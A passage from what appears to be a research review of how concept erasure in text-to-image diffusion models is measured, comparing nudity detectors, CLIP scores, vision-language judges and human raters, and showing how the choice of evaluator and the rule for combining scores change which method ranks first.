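None of the studies cited here reports results from CLIP, a classifier and human raters for the same set of erased models. In Gandikota and colleagues' study, 13 participants gave low ratings to ESD's imitations of artists, which is consistent with the large LPIPS distance that Farashah and colleagues report for ESD. However, the two teams used different images, and neither result shows whether people would rank several methods in the same order as LPIPS or CLIP.

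Wei and colleagues' hand-labelled images of objects could provide such a comparison if the team also published how often each classifier and the human labellers found the erased object in each method's images.

For celebrities, the closest comparison is from Wu and colleagues, who used a VLM judge instead of people. ESD scored better than CEASE on LPIPS for the erased celebrities (0.545 against 0.478) and almost the same on CLIP score, but the judge recognised the celebrity more than six times as often in ESD's images. The judge's result is the most relevant to someone who doesn't want a model to produce their face, but Wu and colleagues didn't have people check its answers.

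## How far people and vision-language judges can serve as the reference

When automatic evaluators disagree, researchers often look at the images themselves to decide which one is right. Xiang and colleagues did so when they overruled the celebrity detector, and Farashah and colleagues did so when they called NudeNet's detections of clothed people false positives. The case for treating people as the reference rests on three premises:

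- A concept is gone when people no longer recognise it in the model's images.
- People agree with one another about what they recognise.
- The images they look at represent what the model produces.

If all three hold, an automatic evaluator is accurate to the extent that it matches people's judgments, and the correct ranking of erasure methods is the one people would give.

### Recognition as the test

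Whether people can recognize a concept in an image is a suitable test for most of the reasons for erasing it. A platform wants to keep nudity away from its users, and a celebrity objects to a generated face because other people will mistake it for theirs. A statistical trace that only a classifier can find harms neither the platform nor the celebrity.

But raters can judge whether a concept has been erased only if they can recognise it. Nearly everyone can recognise a nude body, but someone who has never seen Taylor Swift would count every portrait of her as a successful erasure, and few people other than anglers could tell a tench from a carp. Artistic style is even harder to recognise. Participants in Gandikota and colleagues' study had trouble telling similar artists apart, even with real works for comparison. Art historians would probably have done better, but an artist who fears losing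 customers to imitations may care more about what those customers notice.

People can also recognise a concept only if it appears in the images. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models that no longer generated a concept when prompted for it. During generation, they added a fixed direction, computed from the original model's activations, to the erased model's activations. They counted the concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with a random direction and the difference was significant. This happened for 37 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method under one setting, and for 22 under another.

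The added direction carries information from the original model, so these results don't prove that the erased models had kept the concepts. But they show that a model can pass every inspection of its ordinary output and still draw the concept when someone with access to its weights intervenes. Human judges can establish that a concept is absent from a set of images, but their conclusion applies only to the conditions under which those images were generated.

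### How far raters agree

The most detailed human study comes from Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the paper cited above as *EBSG* after the method it proposes. The team's main evaluator is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model that gives each image one of four labels. For nudity, the labels mean roughly this:

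- Not relevant: the image contains no human figure.
- Safe: a person is present and fully covered.
- Partial: some sensitive areas are exposed, as with swimwear or lingerie.
- Full: the nudity is clear and explicit.

Seven other rubrics (written instructions for the judge) define the same labels for violence, harassment and other categories. The paper's main measure is the safety rate, the share of images labelled safe or partial.

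To check the judge, Kil and colleagues asked 20 adult volunteers to label 400 images from the unprotected model, SAFREE and EBSG. The volunteers read a one-paragraph version of each rubric and chose among the same four labels, casting 1,662 votes. The team kept the 328 images with at least three votes and compared the judge's label with the majority's. The table gives the percentage of images on which the two labels matched, first with all four labels and then with safe and partial merged, as they are in the safety rate.

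| Category | Four labels | Safe and partial merged | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 83.7 | 93.0 | 43 |
| Violence | 75.0 | 90.0 | 40 |
| Illegal activity | 60.5 | 88.4 | 43 |
| Self-harm | 61.5 | 82.1 | 39 |
| Disturbing | 61.5 | 82.1 | 39 |
| Hate | 57.1 | 78.6 | 42 |
| Shocking | 52.4 | 76.2 | 42 |
| Harassment | 45.0 | 70.0 | 40 |
| **All** | **62.2** | **82.6** | **328** |

With about 40 images per category, these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the merged labels runs from about 81% to 98% for sexual content and from 55% to 82% for harassment. The study therefore gives fair evidence that the judge matches people better on sexual content than on harassment, but little evidence about the order of the categories in between.

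Kil and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers agreed with one another, so a two-to-one vote counts as much as a unanimous one. This matters because disagreement among people limits how well any judge can do. Suppose each rater independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability q. The majority of three raters is then correct with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If three annotators independently give an image a yes/no label, and each is right with probability q, their majority is right 97.2% of the time when q is 0.9 but only 78.4% when q is 0.7. At a q of 0.7, a judge that was always right would therefore match the majority on only 78.4% of the images. The judge's 70.0% agreement with human labels on harassment could mean that it recognises harassment poorly, or that people do.

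Harassment is a vague category to judge from a single picture, because whether a group is laughing with someone or at them depends on what happened before and who knows whom. The rubric's example of partial harassment is a slightly awkward group, and its example of full harassment is someone sneering and pointing at another person. Many pictures could fall between the two.

Even the nudity rubric has overlapping categories. It gives "topless but wearing bottoms" as an example of partial nudity and "fully exposed breasts" as an example of full nudity, so a topless woman in jeans fits both. Two raters who agree about what is in the picture could therefore choose different labels. If the judge labels the picture as partial nudity, it counts towards the safety rate, whereas Xiang and colleagues would count it as a failed erasure.

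### The judge flags more than people do

The published precision and recall figures contain enough information to reconstruct the full comparison between the judge and the majority.

| Majority's label | Judge: safe or partial | Judge: full | Judge: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or partial | 160 | 51 | 0 | 211 |
| Full | 2 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| Not relevant | 2 | 2 | 79 | 83 |
| **Total** | **164** | **85** | **79** | **328** |

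The judge identified 32 of the 34 full violations, a recall of 94.1%. But it labelled 85 images as full violations, so its precision was only 37.6%. Of the 57 disagreements in the table, 51 are images that people labelled safe or partial and the judge labelled full. The safety rate for the whole set is 64.3% by the majority's labels and 50.0% by the judge's.

Some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if both sides had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions:

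κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.826 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.409) = 0.71

A kappa of 0.71 is respectable, but it depends on merging the "safe" and "partial" labels. Of the 160 images that both people and the judge placed in the merged class, they agreed on the original label for only 93 (58%). The judge's distinction between safe and partial would therefore be of little help to a developer whose policy forbids partial nudity.

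Some of the 51 extra violations may come from the instructions rather than from the judge's reading of the images. Under the full violence rubric, a cartoon style doesn't make a scene less severe, and a weapon, a person and aggressive framing together count as a full violation. The volunteers saw a shortened rubric, which may have left out rules like these.

For decisions about releasing a model, false alarms are safer than missed violations, so the judge's high recall is encouraging. But that recall was measured on 34 images, and its 95% interval extends down to about 81%. The pooled error rates also don't apply to individual categories. Across all eight categories, the judge labelled 18% of the images without a full violation as full violations. At that rate on nudity prompts, it would flag about 18% of the images from even a perfectly erased model. On one set of attack prompts, however,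 it labelled only 1.4% of EBSG's images as full nudity, so its false alarm rate on nudity must be much lower than 18%.

### Which images people saw

A human study can only support a ranking of methods whose images people saw. Kil and colleagues' main nudity comparison covers 12 erasure methods or settings, but the volunteers saw images from only two, SAFREE and EBSG. The team also doesn't report the majority labels separately for each method, so we don't know whether people would rank even these two in the same order as the judge.

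The gap matters most where evaluators disagree. NudeNet ranks SAFREE combined with an add-on called SGF ahead of EBSG on all four nudity tests, while the judge ranks it behind on all four. The volunteers saw no images from the SAFREE and SGF combination. On harassment, EBSG's safety rate is 63.3% and the next best method, TRCE, has 51.7%, a difference of seven images out of 60. The judge differed from the volunteers' majority vote on 12 of 40 images in this category. EBSG's whole lead could come from chance, or from the judge making somewhat more errors on TRCE's images than on EBSG's.

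The 328 images also cover eight categories and three models, so each combination has only about 14. Pooling the categories gives roughly 109 images per model. If a model generates an erased concept in 1% of its images, there is about a one in three chance that the concept won't appear in a sample of that size.

Ranking good methods by human judgment takes far more images. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of images needed from each method is about

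n = 7.8 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

By this calculation, separating a rate of 3% from one of 6% takes about 740 images per method. With three votes per image, comparing two methods would take more than 4,400 votes, well over twice as many as Kil and colleagues collected for three models and eight categories. Many of the images would also be distressing. The volunteers in that study consented after a content warning and could stop at any time. These safeguards are proper, but they make it harder to recruit people for large studies.

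### Whether people confirmed the automatic order

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) presents EraseBench, a benchmark that measures how much erasing one concept damages similar ones, such as tigers when cats are erased. In its human study, 11 participants from the team's own institution each compared 50 pairs of images. One image in each pair came from the original Stable Diffusion and the other from a version with a concept erased by UCE. Participants chose which image had better quality, which had fewer distortions and which matched its text label more closely, or gave a neutral answer.

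People preferred the original model's images for quality and lack of distortions. Their answers for UCE were closer to neutral on how well the images matched the text. Nine new participants then judged images from AdvUnlearn, and most preferred the original on all three questions, according to the supplement to *Erasing More Than Intended?*. Amara and colleagues conclude that human preferences corroborate their automatic metrics.

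That is true of the comparison between original and erased models, which the automatic metrics also put in that order, but not of the order of the erasure methods. Participants never compared an image from UCE with one from AdvUnlearn, and the other three methods in the benchmark had no human study. A direct comparison would have been useful, because an automatic score for visual artifacts (higher is better) puts AdvUnlearn slightly ahead of UCE after "cat" is erased (74.6 against 72.4) but behind after "goat" is erased (69.8 against 75.0). The model that computes this score learned from human ratings of generated images, so its agreement with people is weaker confirmation than it might seem. Participants also saw only concepts that the models were supposed to keep, so their answers don't show whether the target was gone.

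Shi and colleagues used three human raters to check their recovery test on a model from which UCE had erased cats. The raters judged whether each image showed a recognisable cat and met two requirements of the scene in the prompt. Ten of 20 images made with the added direction met all three criteria, compared with one of 20 made with a random direction (p ≈ 0.003, Fisher's exact test).

In a fresh run, the detector also found more cats with the added direction (7 of 48 images) than with a random one (0 of 48). People confirmed that the intervention works for this concept and method, but they didn't compare UCE with the other five erasure methods in the paper, so the study has no human check on which of the six resists recovery best.

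The raters were valuable because the detector responds to fragments. Some images were filled with cat fur but contained no cat, and the detector's score rose from 0 to between 0.1 and 0.2, not far below its cutoff of 0.25. Artistic style caused a similar problem. By the detector's scores, Seurat's style had returned in five erased models, but in the two that Shi and colleagues rechecked, the result depended on whether "pointillism" was available as a competing label. Raters without training in art history might have the same difficulty.

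Xiang and colleagues used human labels differently, to set the thresholds of the combined rule. On those 83 labelled images, the rule gave 15 true positives, four misses and no false positives. The labelled set did not show which model and attack had produced each image, which guards against favouritism. But one threshold, 1.640625, is so specific that it may be the score of a particular image in the sample, so the rule probably fits those images better than new ones.

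The results themselves are better evidence that false alarms are rare. Under the MMA attack, the rule flagged only one image from VisualErase (0.1%), so it can't be raising many false alarms on that model's output. The low rate doesn't show that misses are also rare, because a rule that overlooked all the nudity in a model's images would also produce a rate near zero. The labelled images are the only evidence of the rule's recall, and they give a 95% interval of about 57% to 92%.

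Xiang and colleagues don't say who assigned the labels or how many people did. They also don't report NudeNet's accuracy on the same 83 images, which would have shown directly how much better the rule matches people's labels. The labels support the rule's definition of nudity, but people didn't independently confirm the rule's ranking, in which VisualErase comes first or ties for first on nearly every test.

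### What a vision-language judge adds

A vision-language judge needs no training for each new concept and can apply a definition written in ordinary words. For instance, it can follow an instruction to ignore swimwear or to label an empty room separately.

The judge can also break a verdict into parts. Amara and colleagues use Gecko, in which a language model turns the prompt into a list of questions and a vision-language model answers them from the image. They use Gemini 1.5 for both steps. The score is the average share of correct answers, so a researcher can trace a low score to a specific error, such as a missing animal or a wrong background.

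The choice of questions can change the order of the methods. On concepts the models were supposed to keep, the overall Gecko score was 74.3 for UCE, 68.6 for AdvUnlearn and 67.9 for MACE. But when Amara and colleagues used prompts for objects that look like the erased one and counted only questions about whether an object was present, AdvUnlearn scored 83.1%, UCE 80.3% and MACE 67.1%. The prompts also differed, so the questions alone may not explain why UCE and AdvUnlearn change places. People could have settled which order better reflects the images, but the human study didn't include that comparison.

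### Wording, bias and versions

Small changes to the wording of a judge's prompt can change the labels of many images. Under Kil and colleagues' nudity rubric, the judge labels stylised pictures without clear anatomy "safe", but under their violence rubric it cannot lower the severity because of style. A painting of a stabbing therefore counts as a full violation, while a loosely painted nude may not count at all. Under the nudity rubric, the judge also chooses the lower label when in doubt. The opposite instruction would raise every method's measured nudity rate, most for methods that leave many ambiguous images.

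The cutoff for a "Yes" has a similar effect. If the margins m in Xiang and colleagues' rule come from logits, the usual raw scores of a language model, the probability of "Yes" when "Yes" and "No" are the only two options is

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The two thresholds, 1.0 for anatomy and about 1.64 for composition, correspond to probabilities of 73% and 84%. Accepting LlavaGuard's likelier answer to the same two questions would mean using a threshold of 50%, which would flag at least as many images.

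**Bias.** A judge can be accurate on average and still favour one method, as the language-model judges in Fiedler's study favoured one of two models. None of the human studies described here reports a VLM judge's error rates for each erasure method, so nobody can check whether this also happens with images.

The judge may also be unable to separate images that people can. Kil and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 672 pairs of images from MJ-Bench, a benchmark for judges of generated images, by asking which image in each pair was safer. When it chose one, it was right 94.7% of the time. But it was right on only 41.8% of all pairs, so it must have declared a tie on about 56% of them. Its average of the two percentages, 68.3, is the highest of the 11 models listed, ahead of GPT-4o's 67.7. This supports trusting the judge on clear differences, but comparisons between two good erasure methods often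 depend on subtler ones.

A newer version of a model isn't always a better judge. In the MJ-Bench results that Kil and colleagues reproduce, LLaVA-1.5 chose the safer image in 60.7% of the pairs on which it didn't declare a tie, while a version of LLaVA-1.6 of the same size did so in only 45.6%, which is below chance. Upgrading the judge could therefore change the reported rates, and perhaps the ranking, even if the erased models stay the same. Kil and colleagues reduce this risk by publishing all eight rubrics and using an open model with deterministic decoding, so that anyone can run the same judge again. Other researchers can't do this with a judge that a company serves online once the company changes or withdraws the model.

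## How single-metric reporting shaped the state of the art

Papers that propose erasure methods have seldom run two evaluators on the same images, which is the only way to see whether the evaluators disagree. Most follow a pattern that goes back to the 2023 ESD paper, using one detector to count nude images and ranking the method with the lowest count first.

### The I2P count

Gandikota and colleagues compared ESD with SLD and with versions of Stable Diffusion trained on filtered images. For each kind of exposed body part, they plotted how much NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts fell relative to Stable Diffusion v1.4, and found that ESD had the largest effect.

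They also warned in a footnote that NudeNet gives more false alarms for male genitals. When they checked the images by hand, they found that both ESD and SLD had removed male genitals completely. Such checks matter more as the counts shrink. In the RealEra paper's 2024 table, seven of MACE's 27 detections on the stricter list are labeled as male genitals, the same number as for the unedited model. Leaving that label out would widen MACE's lead over RealEra from four detections to nine.

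I2P became the standard test for nudity and other unsafe content. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the papers behind six methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE, and found that all six used it. The same papers tested other kinds of concepts with between one and 50 prompts per concept.

The best published counts have fallen from 134 for ESD in 2023 to 93 for RealEra in 2024 and eight for TEA in 2026. Much of this is probably real progress, but the counts aren't directly comparable, because ESD's is a number of images and the other two are numbers of body parts. The ESD and RealEra teams must also have used different settings. The unedited model had 796 flagged images in the ESD paper but only 743 flagged body parts in the RealEra paper, although every flagged image must contain at least one flagged part.

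I2P is also a weak test of nudity, because most of its prompts don't produce any. According to the dataset's documentation, which Moon and colleagues cite, NudeNet gave only 2.8% of the images a nudity probability above 50%. They wrote their own prompts for unsafe content and compared seven erasure methods on both sets, with Q16 as the detector. SLD had the lowest flag rate on I2P (16.0%) but came third on the new prompts (33.9%), behind Receler, which trains a small added module, and Selective Amnesia, a fine-tuning method. Five of the 21 pairs of methods changed order between the two sets. On I2P, Q16 flagged UCE's images slightly more often than the unedited model's (35.6% against 33.9%).

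### What papers measured and left out

Wei and colleagues went through nine papers that proposed erasure methods between 2023 and 2026 and recorded what each one measured.

| What the paper measured | Papers (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Erasure, with prompts that name the concept | 9 |
| Image quality | 8 |
| Retention of unrelated concepts | 6 |
| Erasure, with prompts that only describe the concept | 3 |
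| Time needed to erase a concept | 3 |
| Time needed to generate an image | 2 |
| Changes in gender and ethnic bias | 1 |
| Retention of similar concepts | 0 |

The table supports the case for EMMA, Wei and colleagues' own benchmark, which is the only entry in the full version with every box ticked. Some entries are also debatable. For example, ESD gets no credit for indirect prompts, although many of the I2P prompts in ESD's nudity test are indirect.

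The field had plenty of metrics. Of the 20 papers Fuchi and Takagi surveyed, eight used FID on COCO captions, eight used CLIP similarity to the target prompt, and seven used the accuracy of a trained classifier. Five papers each used a metric that no other surveyed paper used.

Here, "single-metric reporting" means relying on one evaluator for each question about each kind of concept, as papers usually did even when they contained half a dozen metrics. The ESD paper used only NudeNet to check whether nudity was gone and only ResNet-50 to check whether an object was gone. The FID and CLIP scores reported beside NudeNet's counts can show that a model avoids nudity by ruining its images, but they can't show whether NudeNet missed nudity or flagged people in swimwear.

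### SalUn at the top of one column

SalUn has very low attack success rates but poor image quality, which makes it a good test of how much single-metric reporting matters. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison with NudeNet as the evaluator, SalUn ranks first or ties for first on ordinary prompts and five of the seven attacks, and comes second on the other two. The six attacks that use prompts or text embeddings succeed against SalUn 5.6% of the time on average, compared with 10.9% for VisualErase and 13.5% for STEREO. A paper that reported only this average would call SalUn the state of the art.

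SalUn's FID in the same comparison is 31.1, while the other eight erased models score between 12.8 and 15.7. Farashah and colleagues also measured a high FID for SalUn, at 36.44. The exact values aren't comparable, because FID varies a lot with the set-up. For example, Gandikota and colleagues printed the 18.76 that SLD's developers had reported for its strongest setting, but measured 25.29 themselves. Still, SalUn's FID is more than 15 points above the others within a single set-up, so the damage is probably real. The CLIP scores hardly show it. SalUn has the lowest, at 23.7, but AdvUnlearn and MACE are only slightly higher, at 24.1 and 24.2.

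Both 2026 papers disclose SalUn's weakness by reporting its FID, and Fuchi and Takagi list FID among the metrics in SalUn's original paper. But the FID is calculated on images generated from ordinary captions, so it doesn't measure whether SalUn responds to a nudity prompt with a clothed person or a broken image.

The ranking also depends on which attacks the average includes. Adding the seventh attack, TINA+, which is largely the VisualErase team's own, raises SalUn's average to 15.3% and puts it behind VisualErase, at 12.1%.

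The damage may come from how SalUn erases nudity rather than from the method as a whole. Fuchi and Takagi reimplemented SalUn and used it to erase 18 objects, styles, characters and celebrities. Its average retention scores were at least 0.99 out of 1 in every category. But the target still appeared in about 90% or more of the images after SalUn was used to erase cats, dogs or frogs, so no single label such as "strong but destructive" fits both these results and the nudity results.

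### Erasing more than the target

A nudity count falls when a model learns to draw people with clothes on, but it also falls when the model stops drawing people. A team that wants a lower count can therefore get one by making the erasure less precise. The ESD paper shows how the test can influence the design of a method. Gandikota and colleagues describe two versions of ESD:

- ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept.
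- ESD-u changes the other layers, so it affects images whatever the prompt says.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" used ESD-x for artistic styles because it does little harm to other artists' styles. It used ESD-u for nudity because many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. That choice was reasonable, but it means the standard test favoured ESD-u, the less selective version of the field's best-known method.

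Moon and colleagues measured how imprecise erasure affects nearby concepts. For each erased concept, they took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to it, generated ten images per word and checked how many matched the word. After erasing unsafe content, ESD produced correct images 12.4% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the unedited model. UCE was correct 57.1% of the time, but it had barely erased any unsafe content. Q16 flagged 60.3% of its images on unsafe prompts, compared with 64.7% for the unedited model.

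Surprisingly, erasing Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, made some models worse at drawing bananas. Receler drew a recognisable banana in only one of ten attempts and ESD in two, compared with eight for the original model. On average across all categories, the three methods that removed targets least thoroughly were also the three that best preserved neighbouring concepts. In 15 of the 21 pairs of methods, the one that removed targets more thoroughly preserved neighbouring concepts less well.

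FID, like CLIP scores on ordinary captions, does not detect most of this damage. After ESD erased unsafe content, the model's FID was 15.7, not far above the original model's 13.2, even though the edited model had lost most of the neighbouring concepts.

### When the detector helps to train the model

A score is also harder to trust when the detector that produces it was used to build the method. Xiang and colleagues train VisualErase on pairs of images, one showing the target and one edited to remove it. For nudity, they use NudeNet to detect exposed body parts and turn the detections into a mask. An inpainting model then paints clothes inside the mask, and they restore the original pixels everywhere else. They later use NudeNet again to help produce both sets of test results.

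If NudeNet misses a body part in a training image, the mask won't cover it and it will still be visible in the "clothed" version. Training moves the model towards that version, and a second term in the objective uses the same clothed images as examples of what to preserve. The model would then learn to avoid the nudity that NudeNet detects but keep the nudity it misses, and the result would count as a success when measured with NudeNet. Xiang and colleagues kept only edits that removed the target, which would prevent this if people checked the edits, but they don't explain how they checked the nudity pairs.

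The team describes the procedure in detail for Taylor Swift. They used the GIPHY celebrity detector to locate her face in 50 images and an image editor to produce six replacement faces for each. They then ran the detector on all 300 results and found that her name never appeared among its top 20 guesses. They later used the same detector's top guess to decide whether an attack had succeeded. All 300 faces passed the check, so it didn't affect which ones the team kept, but it could have affected the editing settings if the team adjusted them until every face passed.

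VisualErase shows little sign of having gained much from this overlap. If training had fitted the model to the detectors' blind spots, we would expect it to score unusually well under those detectors. Instead, it ranks behind SalUn on five of the seven attacks under NudeNet, and behind STEREO on three under the celebrity detector. It might have done even worse without the overlap, so only an evaluator not used in training could show whether the overlap helped.

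Farashah and colleagues avoid the problem with TEA. A language model generates pairs of prompts, one with the target concept and one without it, and training makes the text encoder's outputs for the two prompts hard to tell apart. TEA uses an image detector only in the final test.

### Choosing the evaluator

The team that proposes a method also chooses the evaluator for its main result. Xiang and colleagues state in their abstract that VisualErase limits the highest success rate across seven attacks to 0% for style, 8% for a celebrity and 0.1% for nudity. The nudity figure comes from their combined rule and would be 30.5% with NudeNet. EBSG ranks ahead of SAFREE with SGF under the vision-language judge that Kil and colleagues introduced, but behind it under NudeNet.

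Choice can produce a lead even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each of three independent evaluators is equally likely to favour either one. The probability that at least one of them favours the team's own method is

1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%

Real evaluators aren't independent, so the true probability is lower, but a team that tries several and gives prominence to one will still tend to overstate its lead. Fuchi and Takagi raise a similar concern about two earlier benchmarks, ConceptBench and ICEB, because each appeared in the same paper as a new erasure method. (Their own paper compares 11 methods developed by other teams.)

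Teams don't always report only the most flattering results. The VisualErase and EBSG papers also report NudeNet's results, so readers can see how the ranking changes. Xiang and colleagues kept the celebrity detector's 8% figure in their abstract, although they believe it consists entirely of false alarms. Farashah and colleagues kept NudeNet as TEA's main evaluator, including for the headline results on FLUX.1, even though LlavaGuard flagged far fewer of TEA's images on that model.

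However, publishing both sets of scores doesn't give them equal influence. Xiang and colleagues put the complete NudeNet table in an appendix, and a later paper that cites only one number from VisualErase will probably take it from the abstract or the main results.

### What broader benchmarks did to the order

Benchmarks from teams without a method of their own avoid some of these problems. UnlearnCanvas, from 2024, was an early attempt. According to Wei and colleagues, it measured retention, image quality and compute use as well as erasure, but tested erasure only with prompts that name the concept.

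Moon and colleagues went further, using 33 concepts and about 10,000 prompts for each. They ranked seven methods on nine tasks and concluded that no method was best at everything. The table gives four of those rankings and the average rank across all nine tasks, where 1 is best.

| Method | Removing the target | Resisting attacks | Image quality | Keeping neighbouring concepts | Average of nine |
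|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Receler | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 |
| SLD | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Ablating Concepts | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.7 |
| ESD | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.0 |
| MACE | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Selective Amnesia | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 5.7 |

UCE has the best average although it is second to last at removing the target. This is because five of the nine tasks concern image quality, following the prompt or preserving other concepts, while only three concern erasure and one concerns computing time. If erasure and preservation were weighted equally and time were excluded, Receler would have the best average, with 2.8 to UCE's 3.4.

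A method's overall rank can also be misleading about how well it erases a particular concept. UCE was the best of the seven at erasing celebrities, who appeared in 0.1% of its images, and the worst at erasing unsafe content. A developer who needed to remove nudity and picked the top-ranked method overall would get a model whose images Q16 flags almost as often as the original model's.

A benchmark that covers more tasks doesn't necessarily use more evaluators for each one. Moon and colleagues rely on Q16 alone for unsafe content, and Q16 detected only 5.8% of generated nude images in Liu and colleagues' test. For styles and characters, they use a vision-language model that is about 83% accurate. They argue that such scores still capture relative differences between methods, which is true only if the evaluator makes similar errors on every method's images.

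Besides the problem with descriptive prompts, Wei and colleagues found that most of the five methods they tested preserved similar concepts less well than randomly chosen concepts. Most of the five still matched or improved on the original model's FID. Eight of the nine papers in their survey measured both erasure with explicit prompts and image quality, a combination that could easily have missed both weaknesses.

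### A leaderboard with very few images

Mansi and colleagues built their eval-unlearn library so that twelve methods could run under the same conditions. They publish the nudity results in Imperial College London's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, which combines a safety score S and a quality score Q:

BenchScore(α) = α × S + (1 − α) × Q

The leaderboard gives this score for α = 0.6, which favours safety, and for α = 0.4, which favours quality. It sorts the methods by the average of the two scores. The table shows seven of the twelve methods, with attack success rates in percent.

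| Place | Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | FID | α = 0.6 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SSD | 0 | 0 | 8 | 157.9 | 0.824 | 0.792 |
| 2 | MACE | 4 | 0 | 8 | 133.2 | 0.796 | 0.812 |
| 3 | SLD | 2 | 0 | 0 | 133.4 | 0.777 | 0.767 |
| 4 | UCE | 6 | 10 | 8 | 129.7 | 0.738 | 0.781 |
| 9 | ESD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 242.1 | 0.647 | 0.543 |
| 11 | TraSCE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 231.0 | 0.576 | 0.400 |
| 12 | Concept Steerers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 236.6 | 0.488 | 0.357 |

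SSD weakens the weights most closely tied to the concept, while TraSCE and Concept Steerers steer the model during generation. Three methods have 0% attack success in all three attack columns. They would have tied for first in a ranking by attack success alone, but they finish ninth, eleventh and last.

Solving the two published scores for safety (S) and quality (Q) gives about 0.89 and 0.73 for SSD, and 0.77 and 0.84 for MACE. SSD therefore leads when α, the weight on safety, is above 0.48, and MACE leads when it is lower. The data don't determine which side of 0.48 α should be on.

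The results also seem to come from very few images. The I2P rates are all multiples of 2%, the Ring-A-Bell rates are multiples of 10%, and the MMA rates are consistent with multiples of one twelfth, which suggests 50, 10 and 12 prompts respectively. If so, the 8% MMA rate for SSD and MACE is a single image, and a score of 0 out of 10 on Ring-A-Bell is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The FIDs are all above 125, which also suggests small samples, since FID rises sharply when there are few images.

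ESD's low rank may also reflect this particular implementation, since identical test conditions don't guarantee that each method runs with settings that suit it. ESD's FID is nearly twice MACE's here, but in Xiang and colleagues' comparison on 30,000 captions it was 13.6, slightly better than the original model's.

### How the combining rule picks the winner

An average lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. A product does so much less. Suppose two methods have these scores for erasure and retention, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

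| Method | Erasure | Retention | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

A ranks first by the average and B ranks first by the product. Both may be unusable, because A has lost most of what it should preserve and 30% of B's images still show the target.

Fuchi and Takagi chose a product for EraseEval because they consider each of its criteria essential. They multiply four parts and take the fourth root:

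M = (M₁ × M₂ × M₃ × M₄)^(1/4)

M₁ covers prompts that name the target, M₂ covers prompts that only suggest it, and M₃ and M₄ are the normalised CLIP and CMMD scores for ordinary captions. A low score on any of the four lowers the total, and a zero on any of them makes the total zero. SDD has the second-best M₁ on objects (0.937) and the best M₂ on styles (0.578), but its total is 0 in every category because its M₄ is 0.

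The rule also reverses the order of two methods in Fuchi and Takagi's celebrity results. MACE leads SPM on a plain average of the four parts, 0.888 to 0.877, but SPM leads on their total, 0.871 to 0.868. The results cover only four celebrities, so a gap that small is weak evidence that either method is better.

The order of the calculations can matter more. Fuchi and Takagi average each part over all the concepts in a category before they multiply, which can hide a complete failure. On prompts that only suggest an artist, SalUn's M₂ is 0 for Van Gogh, Monet and Hokusai and 0.92 for Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary illustrator. These values average 0.23, which still leaves SalUn with a total of 0.688 for styles, ahead of FMN's 0.654. Calculating a total for each artist and then averaging the four totals lowers SalUn to about 0.24 and FMN to about 0.34. FMN drops less because it has a zero for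 only two of the artists.

When erasure is nearly complete, both products and averages can favor a method that produces the target several times as often. Suppose method C shows the target in 1% of its images and has a retention score of 0.90, while method D shows it in 4% and has a retention score of 0.94. D scores higher on both the average (0.950 to 0.945) and the product (0.902 to 0.891), although it produces the target four times as often.

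## Which signal a safety claim should rest on

A low flag rate can appear in support of three quite different claims about an erased model, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low rate | This model rarely produces nudity on these prompts | A named set of prompts, and an upper limit on the rate that allows for what the evaluator misses |
| Comparison | This method is safer than that one | Both methods on the same prompts, and an evaluator that makes similar errors on both or a separate correction for each |
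| Removal | The concept is gone from the model | Evidence about the model itself as well as its images |

A company that runs a generator on its own servers mostly needs the erased concept to appear in few outputs, because it controls the settings and can block some prompts. Someone choosing between erasure methods needs a comparison of them. Anyone who publishes a model's weights has more reason to care whether the concept has been removed from the model, because users can then change the model or the way it runs.

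Claims about low rates always depend on the prompts. Farashah and colleagues build this into their definition of risk for a model M and a distribution of prompts P:

risk(M, P) = average of φ(M(p)) over prompts p drawn from P

Here φ is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 otherwise. The risk for TEA, the paper's own method, depends on the prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, NudeNet flagged 5.4% of TEA's images for the MMA prompts and 10.7% for the P4D prompts. The paper also proves an upper bound on the risk after erasure, but that bound too applies only to prompts from a given distribution.

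A low rate per image can still mean a high chance of failure for a persistent user. If each image independently has a 1% chance of showing nudity, a user who generates 100 images has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

Missed detections are the main danger for a claim that a model rarely produces the erased concept, while false alarms are the main danger for a comparison of well-erased models.

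### Keeping NudeNet for comparability

Farashah and colleagues call LlavaGuard more appropriate for judging the FLUX images of clothed people that NudeNet flagged. They still use NudeNet for their main results so that readers can compare those results with earlier work.

There is a good case for keeping NudeNet, because it is free, quick to run and familiar, and because a fixed choice prevents a team from switching to whichever evaluator scores its method best.

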